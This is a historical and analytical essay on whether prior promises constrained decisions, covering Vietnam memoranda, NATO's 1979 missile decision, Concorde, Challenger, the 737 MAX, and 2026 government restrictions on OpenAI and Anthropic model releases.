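| Keep South Vietnam and its neighbours out of Chinese hands | 20% |
| Let the South Vietnamese enjoy a better, freer life | 10% |

He added that the aim was "NOT" to "help a friend". The percentages are one official's rough judgement in a first draft, and he didn't derive them from anything. But they count against a literal reading of the Johns Hopkins speech, because an official planning the war did not think the United States was there for South Vietnam's sake.

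McNaughton's percentages are nearly as hard to explain by simple self-interest, since the largest concerns promises. He wrote that, however the war went, the United States "must have kept promises, been tough, taken risks, gotten bloodied" and hurt the enemy badly. He listed the communists, the South Vietnamese, the allies and the American public as the audiences who would be watching. In Vanberg's experiment, students treated the person they had promised better than a stranger with the same hopes. McNaughton was worried about the others who were watching, so his 70% is a guess at the audience cost of breaking a promise rather than at what the United States owed Saigon.

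McNaughton also considered how to leave if the effort failed. He suggested publicising how uniquely hopeless the South Vietnamese case had been, or waiting for the next coup or anti-American "tantrum" and using it to "ship out", perhaps after warning the South Vietnamese to "shape up". This was a cruder version of Eisenhower's demand for performance, and McNaughton wanted it as an excuse for leaving. A government that has ignored its own exit clause for ten years can still use it that way, though other governments may doubt that the condition suddenly matters.

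Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave the promise more weight than anyone. In *Paper by Secretary of State Rusk*, written in the summer of 1965, he told President Johnson that the integrity of the American commitment was "the principal pillar of peace throughout the world", and that if it became unreliable the communists would draw conclusions that would lead to American ruin. Rusk didn't circulate the paper before giving it to Johnson, so he had little reason to posture in it. He did recognise limits to the commitment. The United States would have to leave if the South Vietnamese asked, and it could not abandon them so long as they were prepared to fight for themselves. He also wanted Saigon's leaders told bluntly that they must earn American help "by their own performance".

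A condition works only if the party that set it can bear to enforce it, and by 1965 Rusk thought his government couldn't. His paper explained that withdrawing American help from Saigon would be a disaster for the United States, yet he still wanted to threaten to withdraw it. South Vietnamese leaders who understood his reasoning had little reason to reform.

George Ball, Rusk's deputy, believed that his colleagues had greatly exaggerated the damage a compromise in Vietnam would do to American credibility. In *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, a memorandum of 1 July, Ball (1965) argued that no number of American troops could guarantee victory and proposed a settlement while there was still room to manoeuvre. Once American units suffered heavy casualties, he warned, the country would have started "a well-nigh irreversible process" and could not stop short of its full objectives without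 national humiliation. He thought humiliation more likely than success, even after "terrible costs".

Ball and McNaughton agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. McNaughton warned in his draft that once American troops were in, it would be difficult to withdraw them without admitting defeat. The Defense Department's historians discussed the two men together in the passage reproduced in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, and noted how often the word "humiliation" appeared in official memoranda that spring and summer. Ball argued that the promises of 1954 to 1964 had created some penalty for leaving, and that a large army would create a much bigger one. He was asking Johnson to compare the penalty for leaving in July 1965 with the penalty for leaving two years later, rather than with the losses already incurred.

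Ball lost the argument, and seems to have expected to. In *Interview II* (Ball and Mulhollan, 1971), he described the memoranda he had sent Johnson from October 1964 to the middle of 1966 as a gradual "falling back" from a more categorical original position. Though he was the leading opponent of escalation, his longer paper on withdrawal, *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet-nam* (Teaching American History), already allowed for American troops to stay a considerable time during negotiations so that their departure would not look undignified.

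#### Did the promise decide?

Johnson's own reasons for fighting in Vietnam are the first evidence against the view that the promise compelled him. In Herring's account of his taped telephone calls, Johnson expected no quick victory and told McNamara that not even 150,000 troops would end the war. He went ahead because he equated withdrawal with cowardice, talking of those who would "tuck tail and run", and because he feared for American prestige and his programme of reforms at home. Some scholars whom Herring discusses think that Johnson inherited a commitment and had little choice. Others think that he had considerable room to seek peace and chose war for reasons of domestic politics and personal credibility. Logevall (2004), in *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam*, disputes the view in much of the literature that a negotiated withdrawal was unthinkable for any president.

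The size of the war is also hard to trace to a promise, since nothing Eisenhower wrote could have determined how many battalions to send. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 5*, a history by the Defense Department, describes the debate of March to July 1965 as one about objectives. Officials agreed on 17 battalions in April, then moved to 44 once they had decided that the United States would neither leave nor accept a stalemate.

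Together, the papers suggest that the promise mattered because the United States wanted to protect its reputation. Rusk's paper is the best evidence that the promise itself mattered, and McNaughton's weights are the best evidence against the idea that the United States felt bound to South Vietnam. The wording of the 1954 letter had little influence. A president could turn its conditional offer of aid into a national pledge if he wanted to stay, or could have read it as permission to go if he wanted to leave.

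### The neutron bomb and the NATO missiles

Both sides of the 1979 decision had a recent reversal in mind. In 1977 the Carter administration planned to produce neutron warheads for short-range missiles and artillery in Europe. These kill more by radiation and less by blast than ordinary nuclear warheads, and their supporters thought them suited to stopping Soviet tanks on West German soil. Carter did not want to build a weapon that Europeans would then refuse, so he pressed the allies to accept it in advance. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, faced strong opposition in his own Social Democratic Party. He wanted Washington alone to decide on production, and he insisted that West Germany must not be the only continental country to host the warheads.

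By March 1978 officials had prepared a compromise. The United States would announce production of the warheads and offer not to deploy them if the Soviet Union showed restraint, and the allies would accept them if arms control had failed after about two years. Carter cancelled the announcement at the last moment. On 7 April he deferred production and said his final decision would depend on Soviet behaviour. He had made no binding promise to Schmidt, but Schmidt had spent months arguing for an unpopular weapon on the assumption that Carter wanted it.

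In 1979 the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. On 12 December NATO's foreign and defence ministers decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe from late 1983, and offered Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. Their communiqué said they would examine NATO's needs "in the light of concrete results reached through negotiations". This committed them to a review, but did not specify what result would be enough to cancel some or all of the missiles.

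| Host country | Planned missiles | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 108 Pershing II, 96 cruise | Parliament approved in November 1983; the first Pershings arrived within days |
| Britain | 160 cruise | The first arrived in November 1983 |
| Italy | 112 cruise | Operational from 1984 |
| Belgium | 48 cruise | The government delayed, then accepted the first in 1985 |
| Netherlands | 48 cruise | The government delayed, then agreed in November 1985; none arrived |

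Formal talks opened in Geneva only in November 1981, two years before the deadline. In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately outlined a deal under which the United States would give up the Pershing II and both sides would limit their other launchers in Europe. Their governments rejected it. In October 1983 hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in West Germany and the Netherlands, but the United States still deployed the missiles. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the day after the West German parliament voted to accept the missiles.

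#### Whether Carter's reversal tied NATO's hands

One explanation for this persistence is that after the neutron bomb affair the alliance could not risk another reversal. After April 1978 American officials wanted to prove that Washington could lead, and European leaders wanted a decision that no president could cancel on his own. They got one that specified the number of missiles, the host countries and the year. Backing out in 1983 would have been a second public retreat on nuclear weapons in five years, with Moscow watching. If a retreat does leaders more harm when it looks like a habit, Carter's reversal made the next one more damaging. American officials later recalled the neutron bomb as a failure they must not repeat, which supports this explanation.

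The dates weaken this explanation. NATO set up the group that planned the new missiles in October 1977, six months before Carter's deferral, and Schmidt drew attention to the imbalance in such weapons in a London lecture the same month. In their 1979 communiqué, the ministers justified the missiles by the Soviet build-up, and the Soviet Union went on adding SS-20s throughout the talks. The people in office had also changed by 1983, and none of them had to make up for Carter's embarrassment. Ronald Reagan, Margaret Thatcher and Helmut Kohl, Schmidt's successor, all wanted the missiles on their merits, and Reagan had already ordered the production of neutron warheads in 1981.

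The Social Democrats' conduct is the clearest evidence of whether the promise itself bound anyone. Schmidt had threatened to resign if his party abandoned the 1979 decision, and he kept the party in line while he was chancellor. He lost office in October 1982. A year later the party voted overwhelmingly against deployment, although its own government had helped to write the policy. Schmidt still supported deployment, but most of his party had done so only while it needed him in power. So Carter's reversal probably affected the form of the 1979 decision, by making the allies want numbers and dates, more than it affected the choice to deploy.

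The Dutch government set its own, much more precise condition. In June 1984 it announced that it would take its 48 missiles if the Soviet Union had more than 378 SS-20s deployed on 1 November 1985, and refuse them otherwise. NATO counted 441, and the government agreed to deployment despite fierce opposition at home. The condition specified a number and a date, and satellites could check whether it had been met. This left much less to argue about than Eisenhower's "standards of performance", which only an American president could judge and no president wanted to enforce.

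NATO's looser condition took longer to have an effect. Talks resumed in 1985, and in December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles of this range. The Americans then removed missiles they had spent years installing, although some allied officials wanted to keep them. By then the United States could act on the condition without appearing to retreat, because the Soviet Union was giving up more missiles.

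## Promised delivery and safety warnings: Concorde, Challenger and the 737 MAX

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build a supersonic airliner together, and they attached no conditions to their promises. Within two years the British government wanted to leave the project, but it had no clause to invoke. The Dutch government, by contrast, could later have refused its missiles if the Soviet Union had kept fewer SS-20s.

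Concorde, the space shuttle Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX all involved a promise to deliver, and official inquiries or open archives now show much of what the people in charge knew. The warnings about Concorde concerned money, while those about the shuttle and the MAX concerned safety and were followed by accidents that killed 353 people on board. Concorde is still a good test of whether promises to deliver are hard to break. Britain came to regret its promise, so a wish to sell the aircraft can't explain why it carried on.

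### Concorde: a treaty with no exit clause

*Concorde* (Owen, 2002) reprints the treaty alongside cabinet papers and the recollections of ministers, officials and engineers who met in London in 1998. The treaty's seven short articles committed the two governments to share the work, the spending and the proceeds of sales equally. They set no limit on cost and did not say how either side could leave. In 1973 a minister confirmed to Parliament that there was no break clause (Hansard, 1973).

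The people involved remembered different reasons for leaving a cancellation clause out of the Concorde treaty. Christopher Benjamin, a private secretary at the Ministry of Aviation, asked Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who had done most of the negotiating, about it. Thorneycroft replied that nobody could begin something so large with the French on the assumption that they were going to stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, said her colleagues had pointed out that the omission was extraordinary and were told it was deliberate, because the French usually backed out. Tony Benn, a later minister, told FlightGlobal that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had insisted on the omission because he doubted that France would keep going. If so, Britain left the clause out to keep France in the project, but this also made it harder for Britain to withdraw.

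The British cabinet had doubts about Concorde from the start. The committee that studied the proposal, chaired by R. A. Butler, could not justify it on normal commercial grounds. It expected development to cost about £150 million, with Britain paying half, and sales to fall well below 170 aircraft. Butler told his colleagues he thought they would go ahead and regret it.

A Labour government took office in October 1964 with a large balance-of-payments deficit and decided within days to cancel Concorde. Roy Jenkins, the new aviation minister, was not in the cabinet and learned of the plan the day before ministers approved it. In public the government said only that it wished to re-examine the project urgently. In November a minister still told Parliament that the government had merely asked France for a review (Hansard, 1964).

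Johnman and Lynch (2002), in *A Treaty too Far?*, describe how the government then discovered that the agreement had the full force of an international treaty rather than a commercial contract. Its law officers advised that if France sued at the International Court of Justice in The Hague, Britain would lose and might owe around £200 million. Jenkins feared the political effect as much as the bill, because he thought that whenever money was short, opponents would taunt the government with the £200 million it had thrown away by breaking the law. In January 1965 he told the House of Commons that Britain still had doubts about the project's economics but would stand by the treaty.

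### Exit cost and sunk cost in the cabinet papers

Denza, who had researched the damages, explained that a court would make Britain compensate France for its losses from the withdrawal. If France finished the aircraft alone, Britain would have to pay roughly the share it would have paid anyway, and France would take all the credit. The damages therefore rose with the estimated cost of the aircraft.

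Let C be what Britain still had to spend to finish Concorde, K the compensation it would owe British firms for cancelled work, and q the probability that France would go on alone, sue and win in full. Continuing costs C, and cancelling costs K + qC. Cancelling is therefore cheaper only if

C × (1 − q) > K.

If q is 1, this can never be true, however large C becomes. News that a project will cost more than expected is normally a reason to stop, but under this treaty it raised the cost of stopping by the same amount. (The calculation leaves out income from sales, which ministers expected to be small. In 1966 the cabinet secretary, Burke Trend, thought Britain would recover at most £35 million of the £250 million it would spend.)

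On 5 January 1968 the cabinet had estimates for most of these quantities. Damages might reach £200 million, compensation to British firms would be about £50 million, and cancelling would save about £200 million. Ministers could also wait until the middle of 1969, spending another £100 million in the meantime. The attorney-general thought that if the aircraft was plainly unsaleable by then, Britain could leave lawfully. On these figures, the options compare as follows:

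| Option in January 1968 | Cost to Britain from then on | If France is certain to win | If France has an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel at once | £50m + £200m × q | £250m | £150m |
| Wait until mid-1969, then leave lawfully | £100m + £50m | £150m | £150m |
| Finish the aircraft | £200m | £200m | £200m |

The cabinet decided to wait, which was the cheapest option if the lawyers were right about France's chances of winning damages and Britain's chance to withdraw in 1969. Some ministers had doubted that Britain could withdraw then, since engineers could always claim that more time and money would solve the remaining problems. Others wanted to cancel at once, because the savings would come within two years and the damages only after about three. Their critics replied that this amounted to forcing a loan from the French. The cabinet also asked Benn, then minister of technology, to draft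 conditions for continuing after 1969, preferably a minimum number of firm orders, in an attempt to add the exit clause missing from the agreement made more than five years earlier.

This comparison does not include the money Britain had already spent, about £40 million by the summer of 1966. Trend estimated then that finishing would cost about £210 million more. Eighteen months later, it would still have cost about £200 million, because the estimate had grown almost as fast as Britain paid. Northcraft's point about the cheap final step of an expensive project therefore never applied.

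In March 1969 the attorney-general gave less alarming advice, putting the chance that leaving would bring "unacceptable costs" at fifty-fifty, according to *Concorde's first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019), a British government history blog. If the 1968 figures still held, cancelling at once was now cheaper than finishing. But Concorde had first flown two weeks earlier, and an aircraft that had flown was harder to dismiss as a technical failure. FlightGlobal's *How Concorde's flight impeded UK axe* describes the flight as an influential consideration in the advice. Benn also reminded the cabinet that 16,000 people were building Concorde, 8,000 of them in Bristol, where he was an MP. Ministers postponed the decision again and slowed the spending.

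### Is "Concorde fallacy" a fair name?

Sunk costs can't explain Britain's decision in January 1965 to continue with Concorde, although the name "Concorde fallacy" implies that the two governments went on because they had already spent so much. Britain had expected to spend only about £8 million on the aircraft that financial year, and its lawyers were warning of damages 25 times as large if it withdrew. Trend was comparing future costs, as economics textbooks recommend, when he advised in 1966 that withdrawing could cost nearly as much as staying in, which he called a powerful argument for going ahead.

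Withdrawing from Concorde might have cost Britain less than ministers feared. France withdrew from the AFVG, a joint combat aircraft, in June 1967. History Today describes the consequences for the British government as enormous, and M. J. Michell, a former trade department official, noted that France had withdrawn with impunity. He also came to believe, from conversations many years later, that the French ministry's lawyers had expected to lose a case over Concorde. Jenkins heard hints that France would have given up in early 1965 if Britain had persisted. But Handel Davies, an engineer who saw his French counterpart straight after the first difficult meeting in Paris, had no doubt that French officials meant to sue. If ministers overestimated the penalty, they misjudged a future cost rather than committing the sunk cost fallacy.

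The name fits the decision of 1974 better. Pan American had dropped its options on Concorde, and the hoped-for world market had collapsed. By early that year a joint committee of British and French officials had concluded that the aircraft was commercially unviable and that there had been a "fundamental change of circumstance", which Britain had long hoped to use as grounds for leaving the project. Sakade, writing in the *Kyoto Economic Review*, reports that Prime Minister Harold Wilson would rather have paid the cancellation costs than put in more money, while France wanted to build 19 aircraft instead of 16. Ken Binning, who ran the project for the British government, recalled that Wilson and the French president took fifteen minutes to agree that the honour of both countries required them to finish the 16.

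Even then, British officials thought a French lawsuit quite likely. But Michell also remembered a constant feeling that if the project could only get over the next hump, all would be well. That is much closer to the optimism researchers find in other failing projects. In 1981 a House of Commons committee concluded that Concorde "had acquired a life of its own and was out of control", which matches the last of Ross and Staw's stages.

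Concorde cost British taxpayers about £880 million, and only British Airways and Air France bought it. Nick Gardner, who was responsible for estimating the development cost, said that no economic appraisal had ever shown any chance of recovering it. The ministers of 1962 had wanted the aircraft for prestige and closer ties with Europe, and the treaty then bound their successors to that choice. The term "Concorde fallacy", which means continuing a project because of money already spent, is therefore an unfair description of the British government's decisions between 1964 and 1969, and a partly fair one of its decisions in 1974.

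Ministers had ample warning. Sir Philip Jones, another former head of the project, said the cabinet reviewed it every three to six months to decide whether to cancel it, and joked that the first aircraft should have been named after the attorney-general. Warnings met more resistance inside the British Aircraft Corporation. In 1967 Peter Champion, whose job was to forecast the aircraft's final weight, cost and timetable, produced figures far gloomier than the official ones. One early reaction was that his paper was "dangerous nonsense". The managing director told him to tear it up but later accepted its analysis, and the forecasts turned out to be slightly too optimistic.

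### Challenger: a promised number of flights

NASA, the American space agency, had promised a schedule of shuttle flights, though no treaty obliged it to launch on a given day. The shuttle was supposed to replace most other American rockets and recover much of its cost by flying often. NASA sold places on it to satellite companies and reserved others for the military. In 1985 NASA flew nine missions and projected 24 a year by 1990.

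Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission to find out why. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes how commitments to customers became a requirement to launch a certain number of flights a year, on time. The shuttle programme's staff and equipment could not keep up. A National Academies assessment published after the accident put the sustainable rate for the three remaining orbiters at 8 to 10 flights a year. Scaled up to four orbiters, that is 11 to 13, about half of what NASA had projected.

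A U.S. congressional committee that held its own inquiry admitted that Congress and the administration had contributed to the pressure on NASA by treating a reliable schedule at internationally competitive prices as a near-term goal.

#### The call on the eve of launch

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Hot gas had reached or damaged these rings on several earlier flights. On the evening of 27 January, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, spoke by telephone with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the work. Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued that cold rubber would be slow to seal the joint. Thiokol recommended that NASA not launch if the rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest flight so far.

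Marshall's managers challenged the evidence. Witnesses recalled that Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project there, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. A senior manager told the vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend a launch without the engineers' support, and one of them, Joe Kilminster, signed the recommendation. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position, at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer".

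Marshall's managers did not tell the officials above them, who made the final decision, that Thiokol had first advised against launching. The Rogers Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call, and that the team making the key decisions during the countdown did not include one.

The engineers were asking for one postponement, and a delay of a day or two would have done NASA little harm, but Mulloy's question suggests that he was also thinking about later flights. If he accepted 53°F as a limit for this launch, he would have to apply it to every later one. NASA would then lose many winter mornings, which could keep it from making the two launches a month it had promised.

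#### The damage that became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the idea that managers knowingly gambled for the sake of the schedule. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises her account as "the normalization of deviance". The joint was not supposed to let hot gas reach the rings. When it did, engineers and managers studied the damage, found that the joint had still held and accepted that much damage as tolerable. If a later flight brought slightly more, they accepted that too. Thiokol's engineers had taken part in these reviews for years, and by January 1986 a damaged ring no longer counted as a reason to stop flying.

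On this account, the managers on the call followed their rules. NASA expected an engineer who wanted to stop a launch to show data, and Thiokol's data looked inconclusive because one flight on a warm day had also had trouble with its O-rings. NASA had delayed this mission several times in the preceding week, for reasons including bad weather and a stuck hatch handle. An agency willing to sacrifice safety to stay on schedule would hardly have stopped a countdown for a hatch handle. NASA's rules covered the handle but contained no temperature limit that clearly applied to the O-rings.

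The same facts can also count against the managers. The data became persuasive once the commission compared all the flights. All four flights with rings at 63°F or below showed damage or scorching, versus three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Thiokol and NASA had these records on the night of the call, but nobody compared them. Boisjoly had warned his superiors in writing six months earlier that a failed joint could kill people, so at least one person had not come to regard the damage as normal. Thiokol also reversed its position within about half an hour, with no new evidence, which looks more like a response to a customer than the slow drift Vaughan described.

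The two explanations are compatible if the promise affected decisions before that night. Vaughan herself named production pressure as part of the culture that changed what counted as normal. Thiokol had begun redesigning the joint in 1985, and NASA could have stopped flying until the new one was ready. That would have been a very difficult choice for an agency that had flown nine missions that year and committed to many more. Treating the damage as acceptable let NASA keep flying. The promised flight rate may not have made anyone override a known danger on 27 January, but over several years it gave people a reason not to recognize the danger.

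The commission's recommendations covered NASA's promised flight rate as well as the booster joint. According to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the commission blamed the nation's reliance on the shuttle for "a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate" and told the agency to set a rate that matched its resources. In August 1986 Reagan took most commercial satellites off the shuttle, which released NASA from many of its commitments to customers.

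### The 737 MAX: a million dollars an aircraft

The 737 MAX was an updated version of an airliner that American regulators first approved in 1967. In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, its first American customer for the MAX. According to the congressional findings that AirInsight quotes, the contract required Boeing to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest initially ordered 150 aircraft, so the price cuts would have totaled at least $150 million.

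Southwest had good reason to want to avoid simulator training, since sending thousands of pilots to simulators would mean paying for the sessions and losing the pilots' time. Boeing was aiming for what the FAA calls Level B training, which pilots can complete on a computer.

The clause was an unusual sort of promise to deliver, because the FAA would decide whether Boeing had kept it. Boeing had to pay if the FAA required simulator training, whether or not pilots needed it. Boeing could avoid the penalty by building an aircraft that flew like the old one, or by persuading the FAA that it had. The loan officers who refused to downgrade their borrowers, because a worse rating would bring in the bank, had a similar reason to influence a judgement that would go against them.

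#### How Boeing described MCAS

The MAX's larger engines meant that its nose tended to rise in some steep manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

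The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of what happened next. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so it presents the majority's view. They spent 18 months on the inquiry, collected about 600,000 pages of records and conducted some two dozen official interviews.

The investigators found minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting at which staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much stronger and extended it to low speeds. A few hours after approving this redesign, the company asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing did not re-evaluate the redesigned system, according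 to the findings in AirInsight. The FAA approved Level B training, and airlines began flying the MAX in May 2017 with pilots who did not know that MCAS existed.

Boeing's 737 chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, wrote in 2017 that the company would not allow a simulator training requirement and would confront any regulator who proposed one. That same year he tried to dissuade Lion Air, an Indonesian airline with 201 MAX aircraft on order, from putting its pilots through simulator training. A jury acquitted him in 2022 of defrauding Boeing's customers.

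On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX triggered MCAS. A third pilot riding in the cockpit correctly told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew fought MCAS more than 20 times without cutting the power, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157. Pilots who had practised such a failure in a simulator would have had a better chance. But Boeing had told airlines about MCAS between the two accidents, and the Ethiopian crew still lost control. Boeing's earlier silence about MCAS is therefore only part of the explanation, and a design that relied on a single sensor is at least as important.

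#### Southwest or Airbus

Boeing had another reason to avoid simulator training. In December 2010 its rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its short-haul airliner, and within months airlines were ordering it in large numbers. In August 2011 Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The committee listed competition with the A320neo first among the causes. According to its finding, reprinted in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, financial pressure led Boeing to cut costs, keep to the programme's schedule and avoid slowing the production line.

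The dates suggest that competition from Airbus, more than the Southwest contract, was the underlying cause. Boeing committed to an updated 737 four months before it signed with Southwest, and the aircraft appealed to airlines largely because their existing pilots could fly it with little extra training. Boeing told other customers the same thing. It also tried hard to keep Lion Air's pilots out of simulators, though their training did not directly concern Southwest. If Lion Air had required simulator sessions, regulators might have started asking questions, which would have endangered the Southwest terms, but the decision would also have hurt Boeing's sales case everywhere. The 2013 minutes fit both explanations, because either concern would have made Boeing worry about training.

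The contract's main effect was probably to make a simulator requirement more expensive for Boeing. Even without the clause, Boeing would probably have aimed for Level B training as a selling point. A simulator requirement late in the programme would then have been an embarrassment and a competitive setback, which managers might have weighed against what they were learning about MCAS. The clause added a payment on every aircraft for Southwest. But the $150 million total was small next to the expected sales of the MAX, so the clause alone is unlikely to explain Boeing's conduct. In January 2020, with the whole fleet grounded, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

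### Who was promised, what leaving cost and who knew

| | Concorde | Challenger | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the promise | France, by treaty | Satellite customers, the military, Congress | Southwest, by contract; other airlines in sales talks |
| What the maker promised | To pay for and build half of the aircraft | A rising number of flights a year, on time | No simulator training for existing 737 pilots |
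| Cost of leaving | Up to £200 million in damages, if France sued and won | Little for one delay; much of the winter schedule for a temperature rule | At least $1 million for each Southwest aircraft, and a selling point |
| Did the warning reach whoever decided? | Yes, many times | No, Marshall's managers did not pass it on | The FAA approved the training without knowing how strong MCAS had become |

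Concorde most clearly supports the view that a promise binds when leaving it costs something. The British government knew the facts and wanted to withdraw, but it stayed in, and according to its private papers the treaty was a main reason. Those papers included a figure for the cost of leaving, so ministers could argue about it. France's withdrawal from the joint AFVG aircraft project in 1967 also suggests that the obligation came more from the particular agreement than from the friendship between the two countries.

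In the other two cases, admitting a problem would have had modest consequences at the time, and the people who would have had to admit it controlled what the decision-makers heard. Marshall's managers treated the O-ring dispute as settled at their own level. Boeing knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, a delay he judged catastrophic, but did not tell the FAA. Even inside the company, Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved MCAS without fully understanding it, according to the House Transportation Committee.

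The worked example earlier assumed that the person deciding on a release knows the probability of an accident, so a promise changes only how much risk they accept. At NASA and Boeing, promises also seem to have affected the estimates of the risk. Staw's experiment supports giving the final decision to someone who did not make the promise, but that would not have helped much in either case. The NASA officials who approved the launch had not been on the call with Thiokol, and the FAA had promised Southwest nothing, but both relied on reports from people with a schedule to meet or a sale to protect.

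## AI releases after promises to governments, partners and customers

British ministers could estimate the cost of leaving Concorde, and Boeing's contract with Southwest stated the cost of a simulator requirement. AI companies have rarely made promises that precise. Between August 2025 and December 2026, OpenAI agreed to let a government examine its models, planned a launch for October, supplied a partner under contract and told its users what would happen to an old model. In each case, circumstances changed and the company had to decide whether to go on as before.

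### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

On the evening of 2 June 2026, hours after President Trump signed his order on testing frontier models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the order "gets the balance right". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist* (2026) quotes the post and reports that OpenAI had worked with the White House on the order.

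OpenAI promised to take part in the framework before it existed. The White House had given its agencies 60 days to design it, and the outline in the order was vague on points that later mattered. Developers would "collaborate" with officials to choose the trusted partners who got early access, but the order set no number of partners, no procedure for settling disagreements about them, and no limit on how long the public would wait after the partners had the model. The director of the National Security Agency was to decide which models the framework covered using classified benchmarks, which the agencies also had yet to write.

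OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, a reference to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that Altman told his staff the government would approve access customer by customer.

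On 26 June about 20 companies got the model. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which would give officials less power than approving each customer. Altman's remark on X that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", which TechCentral quotes, suggests that the Axios account is the right one.

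The June order gave officials no power to stop the launch, because it barred reading its testing section as authority for mandatory licensing. But OpenAI had agreed in principle to let them help choose the first customers, and the company had no finished rules to cite if it thought they were asking too much. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order voluntary in form but noted that the government would manage the review window before a release. The order also left every agency's existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic, so when the White House made its request, OpenAI had just seen that the government could take a model off the market.

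It is hard to say how much of the restriction came from the promise, because OpenAI had its own reasons to start small. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI placed the model below the "critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, but still gave the uncertainty of such tests as a reason for a phased release. Without the promise, OpenAI might well have begun with selected partners anyway, though probably with more than 20, and it would have picked them itself.

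Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic's withdrawal, so fear of a legal order can't explain all of its cooperation. The promise may not explain the early cooperation either, since the previews began around or slightly before the time Trump signed the order. The approval of individual customers came later. On 24 June, the day before the request became public, Altman discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department had issued the order against Anthropic. The promise gave officials a basis for their request, but the chance of a legal order seems to better explain why OpenAI accepted a condition it openly disliked.

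The restriction delayed OpenAI's public launch by about two weeks. A notice on its developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, set the launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", so it evidently accepted the limit mainly because it expected resisting to take longer. IBTimes UK treats the episode as an embarrassment for Altman, though it concedes that officials may have hardened the framework after he endorsed it. He endorsed it before anyone had written the rules, and officials then improvised them during the launch.

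### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's 12 June order to Anthropic covered two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Anthropic had designed Fable 5 for the general public and lifted some of the safeguards in Mythos 5. According to The National, the order applied to "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside". Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, TechCentral reported, probably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. The company complied but complained that the department had cited only a vague risk that the models might fall into the wrong hands.

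Anthropic's promises played no part in this. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 lost it regardless of what the company had told them. One, a legal startup, sued the government, arguing that the loss had done it existential harm, according to IBTimes UK. A legal order may therefore reduce the audience cost to a company of letting its customers down, because they can see who made the decision. OpenAI had agreed to a request, so it had to explain its decision to its customers. In its launch announcement, it told them it didn't want such a process to become the default.

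On 26 June Anthropic said that the government had allowed it to supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and OpenAI began supplying GPT-5.6 to its approved partners. Anthropic was under a legal order while OpenAI had agreed to a request, but this difference hardly mattered to customers outside both groups.

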